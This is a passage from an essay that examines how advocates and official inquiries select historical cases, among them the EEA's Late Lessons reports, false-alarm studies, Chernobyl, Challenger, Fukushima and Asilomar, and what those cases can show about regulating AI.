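3. The scientists share results with colleagues in their network, and everyone revises their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
4. Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists and update in the same way.
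5. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

The process repeats until the scientists agree. With ten patients per test, B succeeds fewer than five times in about 26 per cent of tests through bad luck alone. If 20 scientists are all testing B, the propagandist therefore has about five misleading results to pass on in each round. In a fair sample, one result of four successes in ten should shift a listener's odds by a factor of about 1.5 against B, but the policymakers get every unlucky result and only some of the others.

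In each round, the scientists' evidence on average raises policymakers' confidence in B by some factor, and the propagandist's evidence lowers it by another. If the propagandist's effect is stronger, a long scientific debate makes policymakers' beliefs less accurate, even though the extra time may help the scientists find the truth. Some policymakers hear the same result twice, from a scientist and from the propagandist. When the modellers removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the general pattern remained.

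Policymakers do better when they listen to more scientists, when B is much better than A, and when each study is large. With 100 patients per test, about 13 per cent of results wrongly favour A, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in 1,000 do. Adding scientists does not reliably help if policymakers still listen to the same number, because the newcomers also produce more misleading results for the propagandist to share. Similarly, the advocate may have more industries to choose from while the audience still hears about three.

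Historical cases are more like small studies than large ones, because an industry's fate depends on wars, recessions and luck as well as regulation. An advocate can also make the cases smaller. In a version of the model where propagandists run their own tests, they do best by dividing their patients among as many tiny studies as possible and publishing only the failures. Dividing a century of motoring into 20 short episodes gives an advocate a similar advantage, because a few of the episodes will probably support almost any lesson.

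The modellers also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. This never made policymakers' beliefs more accurate than reporting two random results, and often made them much less accurate. The policymakers still moved slowly towards the truth, because the results favouring B were stronger on average than those against it. The debate between the two advocates had no similar difference in strength to correct beliefs, since it coded each industry only as harmed or unharmed.

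### Selecting on the outcome

A collection of cases can mislead even if nobody is trying to win an argument. Researchers who want to know why some industries stagnated will tend to study only industries that did. Suppose they find strict early rules in eight of ten such industries and conclude that the rules caused the stagnation. That conclusion would lose its support if eight of ten industries that flourished had strict early rules too.

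Political scientists call it selection on the dependent variable when a researcher chooses cases by the outcome they are trying to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, argues that this biases the conclusions of comparative research. Geddes retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time. Three studies are too few to establish how common the mistake is, but they show that respected scholars can make it.

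Random sampling doesn't remove the bias if the list itself depends on the outcome. An advocate who draws three cases at random from a book of famous regulatory failures will get three harmful cases under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1, not 12.7. AI safety organizations face the same problem when they collect disasters, because they will probably find that an expert warned of many of them. These cases are missed warnings, in which early evidence of harm was sound but nobody acted on it in time. A list of disasters leaves out false alarms, in which people took precautions against a harm that later proved absent or negligible. A reader needs both kinds of case to judge how far to trust a new warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, the best-known collection of missed warnings, has faced criticism for leaving out false alarms.

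The political scientists Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that qualitative researchers need to worry about selection bias even if they only want to understand a particular case rather than generalize from it, as historians may say they do. An account of a single disaster usually includes a judgement about which of its many causes mattered, which is hard to make without knowing how often the same conditions occurred without a disaster.

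### Possibility and frequency

Much of this arithmetic is irrelevant if the speaker isn't trying to show how often something happens. People often cite a precedent only to show that something is possible, or to explain how it came about, and one case can be enough for that. If someone claims that strict early regulation never harms a new industry, a single genuine example of harm refutes them, no matter how many histories their critic read to find it. A supporter of licensing can likewise cite one successful licensed industry to refute the claim that licensing always kills innovation.

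This is a good defence of many precedents, but it limits what they can prove. One harmful case disproves the claim that early regulation never does harm. It does little to show whether early regulation does harm 30 or 70 per cent of the time, because there would be plenty of harmful cases either way.

A long search can also weaken a proof of possibility, because each extra case is another chance for a mistake. Suppose that early regulation had never harmed any industry, but that historians wrongly blame it in 5 per cent of cases. An advocate who searches 20 histories then has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent example of harm. Readers therefore need to check a case more carefully when the whole argument depends on it than when it is part of a large sample.

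A detailed case can do more than prove that an outcome is possible if it shows the steps that led there. A history of one industry might show that a licensing board relied on the largest firms for technical advice, that the firms proposed tests only they could afford, and that smaller rivals then closed. A reader can check whether each of those steps could happen with AI. This makes the case useful even if nobody knows how many other licensing boards behaved the same way.

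The tobacco model has a similar role. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* rejects the view that such models show only what is possible. It presents its own model as realistic enough to describe something with the potential to occur, and relies on historical research for evidence that the strategy worked for the tobacco industry.

Laws on AI usually also require judging how often an outcome occurs. Early regulation can harm an industry and can also protect the public, so each side can easily prove that the outcome it fears is possible. A legislator has to ask how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Safety advocates can fairly answer that if a failure could kill millions of people, they don't need to show that it usually happens. But they need to show more than that it could happen, because a one-in-20 risk and a one-in-a-billion risk would justify very different precautions.

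## How studies of past harms choose their cases

A legislator estimating the odds that a new danger is real might consult the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency gathers environmental information for the European Union and does not regulate. The first volume covers the history of 14 hazards, including X-rays, asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease, and draws 12 lessons from them. A second volume, published in 2013, adds 20 case studies, including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, mobile phones and genetically modified crops. Most of the cases are missed warnings, which the agency calls false negatives.

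### Who chose the cases and who wrote them

The European Environment Agency chose the topics for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) on advice from the volume's editor, the editorial team, an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy for occupational and environmental health. According to the introduction, the aim was to cover a wide range of relevant cases. The introduction does not list the candidates or give a rule for excluding any.

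For the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency approached authors who had already studied their cases at length, many of whom had also taken part in them. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had helped discover the hole in it. Peter Infante, who wrote about benzene, had spent 25 years evaluating and regulating workplace chemicals for the US government. Two Greenpeace scientists helped write the chapter on tributyltin, a poison in paint for ships' hulls. Jim Bridges, who co-wrote the chapter on growth hormones for cattle, had advised the EU at a World Trade Organization hearing on the EU's hormone ban, according to the volume's biographies.

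Such people know the documents better than most outsiders, but several had spent years on one side of the dispute they were describing. The agency told readers about this involvement, asked the authors to be as objective as possible, and gave them all the same questions. The first volume had four:

1. When did the first credible scientific warning appear?
2. What did regulators and other responsible bodies do about it, and when?
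3. What were the costs and benefits of what they did or failed to do?
4. What lessons could help with future decisions?

The agency also told authors to judge decisions by the spirit of the times and not with hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The first question makes that difficult. An author who knows that asbestos kills can search the records until they find a warning, in this case from 1898. An official at the time would have had to pick out the warning about asbestos dust from all the others, but the question doesn't cover those.

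The contributors found the third question the hardest, partly because most were technical experts and not economists. The editors decided that a general cost-benefit analysis was beyond the scope of the book. Outside experts reviewed the chapters. Their review can catch mistakes within a case, but a reviewer of the asbestos chapter has little reason to ask whether the other 13 cases make a fair set.

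### How a case became a lesson

British officials identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. The agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the assumption that cows did not pass the disease to their calves. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, research to check this did not begin until 1989, and it eventually showed that cows did pass it on. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie, the sheep disease many suspected was the source, began only in 1996. Nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were going into food. The government reassured the public that there was no evidence of harm, but it was not trying to collect any. *Twelve late lessons* concludes that governments should pay for research and monitoring early, and should not mistake "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

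The editors drew a different lesson from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs were less hazardous to handle than the chemicals they replaced, and nobody proposed a way for them to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere until 1974, so for several decades there was no warning to heed. The editors concluded that regulators should allow for ignorance as well as for known risks. They suggest that CFCs could have aroused suspicion anyway, because they were artificial, long-lasting and certain to spread everywhere, and that screening out persistent chemicals would make future surprises smaller.

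The BSE lesson is safer to draw than the CFC lesson. Missing evidence means little if nobody has looked for it, and one case is enough to show that a government can forget this. The CFC lesson depends on how often persistent chemicals do harm. The volume includes only those that people found harmful, so it can't show how many useful products a screening rule would block for each disaster it prevented.

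The editors also started with part of their argument, an initial framework from an earlier European project on technological risk. The study they cite as an example of that work is by Andy Stirling, one of the editors. They saw the cases as a chance to test the framework as well as to develop it, but most of the cases had ended badly, so they were unlikely to contradict advice to be more careful.

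### The missing false alarms

Maynard, in a review also called *Late lessons from early warnings*, found the first volume useful but objected that readers cannot tell from it how often regulators get things right. If experts had issued 28 equally well-founded warnings in total and only the 14 in the book came true, half would have been right. If they had issued 1,400, only 1 per cent would have been right, and the agency could still have published the same book.

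Maynard also doubted that anyone could count the false alarms. If a company abandons a drug because of a worrying laboratory test, nobody learns whether it would have hurt patients. An unnecessary ban likewise removes much of the evidence that it was unnecessary, whereas researchers can count the victims of a missed warning.

In the introduction to the first volume, the European Environment Agency asks whether there were any false alarms. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest some, but no suitable examples emerged. According to edie, two possibilities for later study were the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium bug. The millennium bug illustrates Maynard's difficulty. Programmers spent years repairing computers before 2000 and little went wrong, which could mean either that the repairs worked or that many were unnecessary.

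Industry's failure to supply examples of false alarms was weak evidence that they are rare. Critics of regulation had already published long lists of them, which the agency could have checked.

### The study of 88 alleged false alarms

The second volume includes such a check. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from just four publications. A case had to meet two conditions to count as genuine:

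- Regulators suspected a risk and took measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 per cent on the scale they used, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

Hansen and Tickner relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and on journal articles if there were neither. They usually treated disagreement among expert panels as a reason not to call a case a false alarm, and they classified only four of the 88 cases as false alarms.

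| Verdict | Cases | Reason for the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators took no action | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics had ignored another hazard | Nuclear power |
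| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The case met both conditions | Saccharin |

From 1977, the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, though the mechanism seems not to operate in humans. American regulators also held back food irradiation for years after studies whose findings later reviews did not support. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, was as severe as the year before.

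The fourth false alarm was swine flu. In 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease among vaccinated people. By then, they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. Even so, Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable, since the virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919.

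Only saccharin and food irradiation are false alarms about a technology. The other two were about natural threats.

### Whether the definition decides the result

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but their figures can't show that. Only four of the critics' 88 accusations of false alarm held up, which reflects badly on the critics, since they were free to pick their best examples. Nobody counted the precautions, however, so the share that proved unnecessary is unknown. The chapter doesn't count missed warnings either.

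The definition also leaves out the over-regulation of minor risks. The study set out to examine critics' complaint that precaution leads governments to do this as well as to regulate risks that don't exist. If a government spends a fortune on a tiny but genuine danger, the study counts the case as a real risk.

Hansen and Tickner count a mistaken warning as a false alarm only if a government acted on it. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but not for a reader who wants to know how often warnings come true. For example, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and led British parents to refuse the vaccine, but Hansen and Tickner don't count it because no government restricted the vaccine.

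The result depends mostly on the 32 undecided cases. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If it is that hard to show that a substance is harmless, a study will find few false alarms however many harmless products regulators have restricted. The undecided group includes BSE and the human disease linked to it, although the first volume treats BSE as a missed warning. This suggests that the project required less certainty to call a warning right than to call one wrong.

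The share of false alarms depends heavily on which cases are included. In the table that produced the headline figure of less than 5 per cent, Hansen and Tickner classed 32 cases as either real risks or false alarms. Four of the 32, or 12.5 per cent, were false alarms. Counting the table's 11 unregulated alarms as false too would raise the share to 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent. That is too high, since some of the 11 were real dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

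In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to the "real risk" category, arguing that an earlier version of the study had put many highly uncertain risks in it without any demonstrated harm. For example, the study had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and had taken assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Such criteria could classify a non-existent risk as "real", which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some of the cases differently, and they published a verdict on every case so that others could check. They remain confident that genuine false alarms are a small part of the list.

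That earlier version was *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Tickner had reviewed material for the first volume of *Late lessons*, Krayer von Krauss had co-written its chapter on a petrol additive, and Hansen joined the editorial team of the second volume. With so many borderline cases, it would have been better to have people from both sides of the argument sort them independently.

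### A collection with the opposite slant

Aaron Wildavsky's *But Is It True?* (1995) was one of the four publications that supplied most of the 88 cases. Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, had students with no scientific training examine the research behind dozens of environmental and health scares. In the book's conclusion, he calls for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible serious harm before they have proof of it.

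The historian Alan Brinkley reviewed the book in The New Republic's *Balance in the Earth*. He wrote that Wildavsky and the students found no danger nearly as serious as environmentalists had claimed, and made concessions only on CFCs. Brinkley called the examples selective and complained that the book omitted air and water pollution. The complaint about pollution is slightly overstated, because the book has chapters on acid rain and on arsenic in drinking water. But it has no chapter on leaded petrol, where the warnings were right.

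Hansen and Tickner's table attributes seven alleged false alarms to Wildavsky, but they judged that none of the seven qualified as one. They considered five to be real risks, including global warming. The evidence on global warming has since gone heavily against Wildavsky.

Acid rain appears in both collections, as a false alarm in one and a real risk in the other, but the two sides disagree less about the facts than those labels suggest. Wildavsky found no evidence of significant danger except in a few isolated places, such as some high-altitude forests. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1996 US government assessment that found no known damage to most American forests but did find harm to some highly sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. Wildavsky treated damage to mountain forests as an exception, while Hansen and Tickner considered it enough to make the risk real.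 More research on spruce trees wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about how much damage justifies an alarm and about what the controls cost.

The choice of place matters too. Wildavsky's chapter is mainly about the United States, with what its title calls an excursion to Europe. In the agency's first volume, a chapter by the Norwegian scientist Arne Semb discusses dead fish and dying forests. Acid rain was a bigger problem in his part of the world.

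A case is easier to trust when collections with opposite slants agree on it. Wildavsky doubted much of the evidence that CFCs did harm, but he still thought it unwise to let emissions grow without restraint. Both collections also conclude that saccharin was less dangerous than it had seemed.

Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* chose its cases in a better way. The project's grant summary on Grantome describes a plan to take an existing collection of more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973 and use at least two decades of hindsight to judge which had been valid. The book covers 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s and looks for early signs that could have separated the true from the false, such as who raised the alarm and how the media covered it. Someone else had compiled the list before many of the outcomes were clear, so it could include both missed warnings and false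 alarms. It would still leave out warnings that never attracted public attention, and someone has to decide which warnings were true. Hansen and Tickner list seven of Mazur's alleged false alarms in a table and don't accept any of them as false alarms.

### Too cautious, or too close to home?

Some environmentalists think the agency was too timid. Nick Meynen, who wrote about the second volume for an environmental justice project, recommended it but said it combined hard facts with soft conclusions. Meynen thinks that giving each chemical its own chapter hides a common cause of the harms, an economic system that lets companies pass their costs on to others. Meynen also criticized the climate chapter as too lenient on carbon markets, and suggested that the authors feared their employers would find them too radical.

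The second volume's introduction blames irresponsible corporations for most of the historical harms. Meynen's complaint is fairer as a criticism of the remedies, but Meynen, as a campaigner for a different economic model, had an interest in more radical remedies.

Meynen's best point is that the European Environment Agency left climate change out of the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* to avoid a controversy that might have damaged the whole report. Yet the second volume dates sufficient evidence of a link between greenhouse gases and rising temperatures to 1990. Fear of controversy therefore kept a missed warning out of the first volume's cases.

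The European Environment Agency has a stake in its own lessons, though it has nothing to sell. The EU's treaty includes the precautionary principle, and in 2001 the EU and the United States were arguing about how far to apply it and how that would affect trade. Evidence that too little precaution had been expensive helped the European side. The second of the 12 lessons is to do more long-term environmental monitoring, which is close to the agency's own work. The agency says on its website that the project illustrates how costly neglect or misuse of the principle can be, and a project with that purpose will tend to look for missed warnings. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the second volume, attributes opposition to the principle to vested interests and to scientists who don't acknowledge their own ignorance.

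But the agency published material that a lobbyist would probably have left out. It warned in the first volume that too much precaution can be expensive, and it later included a chapter on false alarms. The chapter on cattle hormones, co-written by the EU's own adviser, reports that the EU banned the hormones against the advice of its scientific committee and the World Health Organization.

### Use in the debate about AI

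Advocates of caution have used the study of 88 cases in other debates. The Nature Institute, for example, highlights the result in an article that also discusses genetic engineering in agriculture. The result would be just as convenient for someone warning about AI, but most of the cases concern chemicals, drugs and food, and none concern software.

AI safety writers seem to rarely cite the agency's volumes, though they use some of the same history. *Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, praises governments for negotiating the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that limited CFCs, within two years of scientists accepting the evidence of ozone depletion. It concludes that precaution is warranted now because it is hard to predict what the next AI systems will be able to do. The agency includes the same episode among its late lessons and dates the first warning about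 CFCs to 1974, so the treaty came soon after scientists agreed but 13 years after the first warning.

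## How official inquiries settle on a lesson

The European Environment Agency's case studies were written years after the events. After a famous accident, an official inquiry usually reports sooner. Its account of what went wrong becomes the *official lesson*, and people who cite the accident later tend to treat it as the history itself. But an inquiry works to a deadline and gets much of its evidence from the organizations it is investigating.

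### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its electrical systems. In its report, the Soviet government blamed "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that August. Soviet scientists presented their findings to more than 500 experts at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting in Vienna. Even before the meeting, an IAEA analyst said the accident "certainly was human error", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

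The IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, took a week to write the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The group concluded that the root cause lay in the "human element". The operators had let the power fall too low, pulled out nearly all the control rods and switched off safety systems. INSAG-1 also mentioned a serious design flaw. At low power, boiling in the reactor sped up the nuclear reaction, which caused more boiling. But the report treated this flaw as amplifying the operators' errors. INSAG also warned that it would be surprising if every detail of the report proved correct.

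Six years later, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, moved much of the blame to the reactor's design and the Soviet safety system, partly because of a discovery about the control rods. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the reactor with water beneath it. When the rod was pushed back in, the graphite displaced this water and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom. The emergency shutdown on the night of the accident may therefore have caused the final surge of power.

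Analysts, apparently first in the West, began to suspect the rods because steam alone did not seem to explain such a large surge. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Staff at a similar plant in Lithuania had found it in 1983, and the chief designer had promised other plants a fix but never made it.

INSAG also learned that several of the violations were not violations. A Soviet commission chaired by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, had compared the accusations with the rules in force at the time:

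- **Low power.** Soviet experts had told INSAG that the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts. There was no such rule.
- **Emergency cooling.** The operators had blocked this system, but the rules allowed them to do so with the chief engineer's approval, which they had.
- **Automatic shutdown.** They had disabled a shutdown linked to the turbines. Normal procedures required this at low power.
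- **Control rods.** They had left too few rods in the reactor, which did break a rule. But they thought the rule was only there to help them keep the power even, and the computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes.

Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's design bureau and its scientific supervisor, the Kurchatov Institute, refused to hand over the recorded data, so the commission used radioactive documents from the criminal case, which the Supreme Court kept. He said the institute had considered 13 explanations by June 1986 and accepted only the one involving the rods and steam, then prepared the report that blamed the operators. If he is right, more time would not have helped INSAG much, because the people it relied on were withholding what they knew.

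Steinberg had worked at the plant, so he had his own loyalties. But INSAG-7 also includes a report signed by the reactor's designers, which he says reached essentially the same conclusions as his commission.

The IAEA had an interest too, because its statute gives it the aim of enlarging atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity. Blaming the operators suited that aim, but so did blaming a design that only the Soviet Union used. The new evidence can therefore explain why the agency changed its mind, but its interest cannot.

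INSAG-7 still called some of the operators' actions "most ill judged" and criticized them for starting the test at 200 megawatts when the plan required at least 700. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that only the designers were to blame. INSAG accepted that nobody may ever know for certain whether the rods set off the explosion, but said this did not matter because they could have done so. That is a sensible approach to preventing accidents, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame for Chernobyl.

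Steinberg thinks that most people still remember the 1986 version because the press ignored INSAG-7.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former cabinet member, and it published its findings in June.

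The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* called the decision to launch flawed. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that the seals might not work in the cold. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, had also waived a "launch constraint" on the seals six times in a row. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission criticised Mulloy and the centre where he worked especially harshly.

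The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case as an example of misconduct by an organization, but after years in the archives she decided it was a mistake. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains why she changed her mind. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document showing that engineers had carried out an extra review. A member of the commission was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, but they were on the charts for other parts of the shuttle too. One engineer's memo had warned of "catastrophe", but this was NASA's official term for the worst consequence of a part's failure, and it applied to more than 700 parts.

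Vaughan's own explanation is the "normalization of deviance". Engineers found unexpected damage to the seals after a flight, analysed it and agreed with their managers that it was an acceptable risk. The next successful flight seemed to prove them right, so they accepted somewhat more damage the next time. This went on for years without anyone needing to break a rule.

The commission's choice of witnesses helped hide this. Of the 15 working engineers in the teleconference the night before the launch, it called only the seven who had opposed launching. Its members also searched the documents by keyword, which turned up memos expressing worry without the discussions around them. This is a form of selection on the outcome, because the investigators already knew which part had failed.

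The two accounts are closer than Vaughan makes them sound. The Rogers Commission also observed that NASA and Thiokol had responded to the damage by increasing the amount they considered "acceptable". In a 1977 memo, the engineer Leon Ray wrote that "no change" to the joint was unacceptable. Vaughan accuses the commission of misreporting this as a judgment on the design itself. But the commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes the memo correctly. It also quotes a 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by a colleague, that called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable".

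The main disagreement is about blame. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found Vaughan's book mostly persuasive but objected that people can follow the rules and still be guilty of misconduct. Meiksins also thought Vaughan knew too little about events inside Thiokol to rule out misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said some NASA and Thiokol staff were untruthful after the disaster. That is weak evidence of earlier misconduct, because people also lie about honest mistakes.

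Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and nearly all of them suggested only minor corrections. The managers among them had good reason to like it, since it cleared them of wrongdoing. The one objection came from Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch: "You make us sound like puppets." Still, Vaughan's conclusion is easier to trust because she had expected to find misconduct. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigators adopted her emphasis on organizational causes, partly at her urging.

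### Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The chairman of the Japanese parliament's inquiry called it a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed, among other things, a national reluctance to question authority.

Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asks how nuclear experts kept their credibility after promising for decades that Japanese reactors were safe. He argues that most accounts of the accident let the experts disown it. Some accounts blame extraordinary circumstances, such as the size of the tsunami, and others blame the way the Japanese ran the plant. Downer (2014), in *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster*, adds two more such claims, that the reactor's design was untypical and that engineers can correct its faults. Any of these explanations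 may be true, but they all leave the usual method of calculating safety intact.

That method estimates how often each part of a reactor fails and combines the figures into a probability of disaster. It became established in the United States with a 1975 government study called WASH-1400. Brookhaven National Laboratory, the government's preferred contractor, had refused to use it, saying it would be "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from so little data. A later review found that the new safety studies did not emphasize their uncertainties enough. Downer argues that confidence in such figures discouraged governments from preparing for a meltdown. Workers at Fukushima had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges.

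Disowning accidents as unrepresentative can make a risk estimate look more accurate. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had three accidents in which a core melted: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Chernobyl and Fukushima. WASH-1400 estimated one such accident in about 20,000 reactor-years. By a rough calculation, if that figure had been right for all reactors, the chance of three or more accidents by 2011 would have been about 3 per cent. Excluding Chernobyl as a Soviet design and Fukushima as the result of an exceptional natural disaster leaves one accident, which fits the estimate well.

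The comparison isn't entirely fair, because WASH-1400 studied two American reactors. But leaving out an accident while counting the uneventful years of similar reactors makes the record look better than it was.

A good reply to Downer is that the Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the earthquake and shut down safely, largely because it stood on higher ground. This suggests that the choice of site at Fukushima was to blame. However, the same national regulator had approved both plants, so the public could not tell from its approval which one was safe. Although Onagawa shows that a nuclear plant can survive a tsunami, Fukushima shows that experts can be wrong about which plants will, so the dispute is partly about what the accident is evidence of.

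The Ecologist published the 2014 article with an introduction claiming that the industry had "contrived" its explanations. Downer is more careful in an academic paper, which argues that recognizing genuine ambiguities is often more fruitful than alleging deception.

### Asilomar

The official lesson of the Asilomar conference came mostly from the profession that held it, and no commission investigated the conference. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 150 scientists and physicians met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions based on the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. In the usual telling, the scientists restrained themselves, earned the public's trust and made heavier regulation unnecessary.

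*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls this story near-mythic. Hurlbut argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should take responsibility for governing themselves, rather than the specific rules it produced. He criticizes this approach for what it excludes. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the meeting dealt mainly with laboratory accidents, which scientists could claim to understand best.

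They also invited very few outsiders. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists who took part recalled that the job was to tell the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. Such advice is useful, but giving it is different from asking the public what research it wants.

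Defenders can answer that a few days of discussion could not have settled the ethics of genetic engineering, and that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the first NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves effectively. But this self-regulation was backed by a government agency, since the NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke its rules.

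The public also intervened. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the recombinant DNA experiments there and appointed a panel of residents, who eventually let the work continue under extra conditions. It is hard to tell how much of the later trust came from Asilomar, how much from outside oversight and how much from the absence of a disaster.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, commissioned its own study of the meeting. According to MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), the dangers that prompted the meeting proved effectively nonexistent, and experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. That makes Asilomar a false alarm in the sense used here, although it also seems to have improved laboratory safety. This finding is more credible because an organization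 that raises alarms had little to gain from publishing it. According to the study, the conference also plausibly averted regulation, but whether that was a success depends on how good the regulation would have been.

### The same cases in arguments about AI

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar. They produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, keeping only proposals that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

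The choice of venue invited a comparison with 1975 that nobody had to defend. If the usual story is right, the comparison supports voluntary principles written by experts. But if the rules worked because the NIH controlled research money, it supports giving somebody the power to enforce them. No funder had that power over the AI companies of 2017, which could pay for their own research. Hurlbut's objection would also apply, because most of the people who wrote the principles built AI or studied its risks.

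The organizers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025, called "The Spirit of Asilomar", widened the agenda to include AI's use in biotechnology. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, a historian of genetic engineering who attended describes taking part in debates about biological warfare and in a session on the history that included participants from 1975. The wider agenda answers part of the complaint about excluded subjects, but it does less about excluded people, since participants still came by invitation.

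With the three accidents, the choice of account can change who has to act:

| Accident | Policy for AI suggested by the first official account | Policy for AI suggested by the later or critical account |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Train the people who use AI systems and make them follow the rules | Make developers correct known flaws and warn users about them |
| Challenger | Protect engineers who object, and hold managers responsible for overruling them | Fix safety limits in advance, and have outsiders check whether a developer is relaxing them |
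| Fukushima | Reform the company or country where the accident happened | Re-examine every system that passed the same kind of safety assessment |

A government could adopt both policies in each row. But an AI company has a reason to prefer the 1986 account of Chernobyl, which, applied to AI, puts most of the responsibility on users. A safety group has a reason to cite the reactor's flaws and leave out INSAG's continued criticism of the operators.

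### Aviation as a model of safety

People often cite aviation as proof that testing, licensing and crash investigations can make a dangerous technology safe, as Amodei does in his proposal for regulating AI. Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that experts can know how reliable airliners are, but not by calculating it in advance, which is a reason to be cautious about this precedent.

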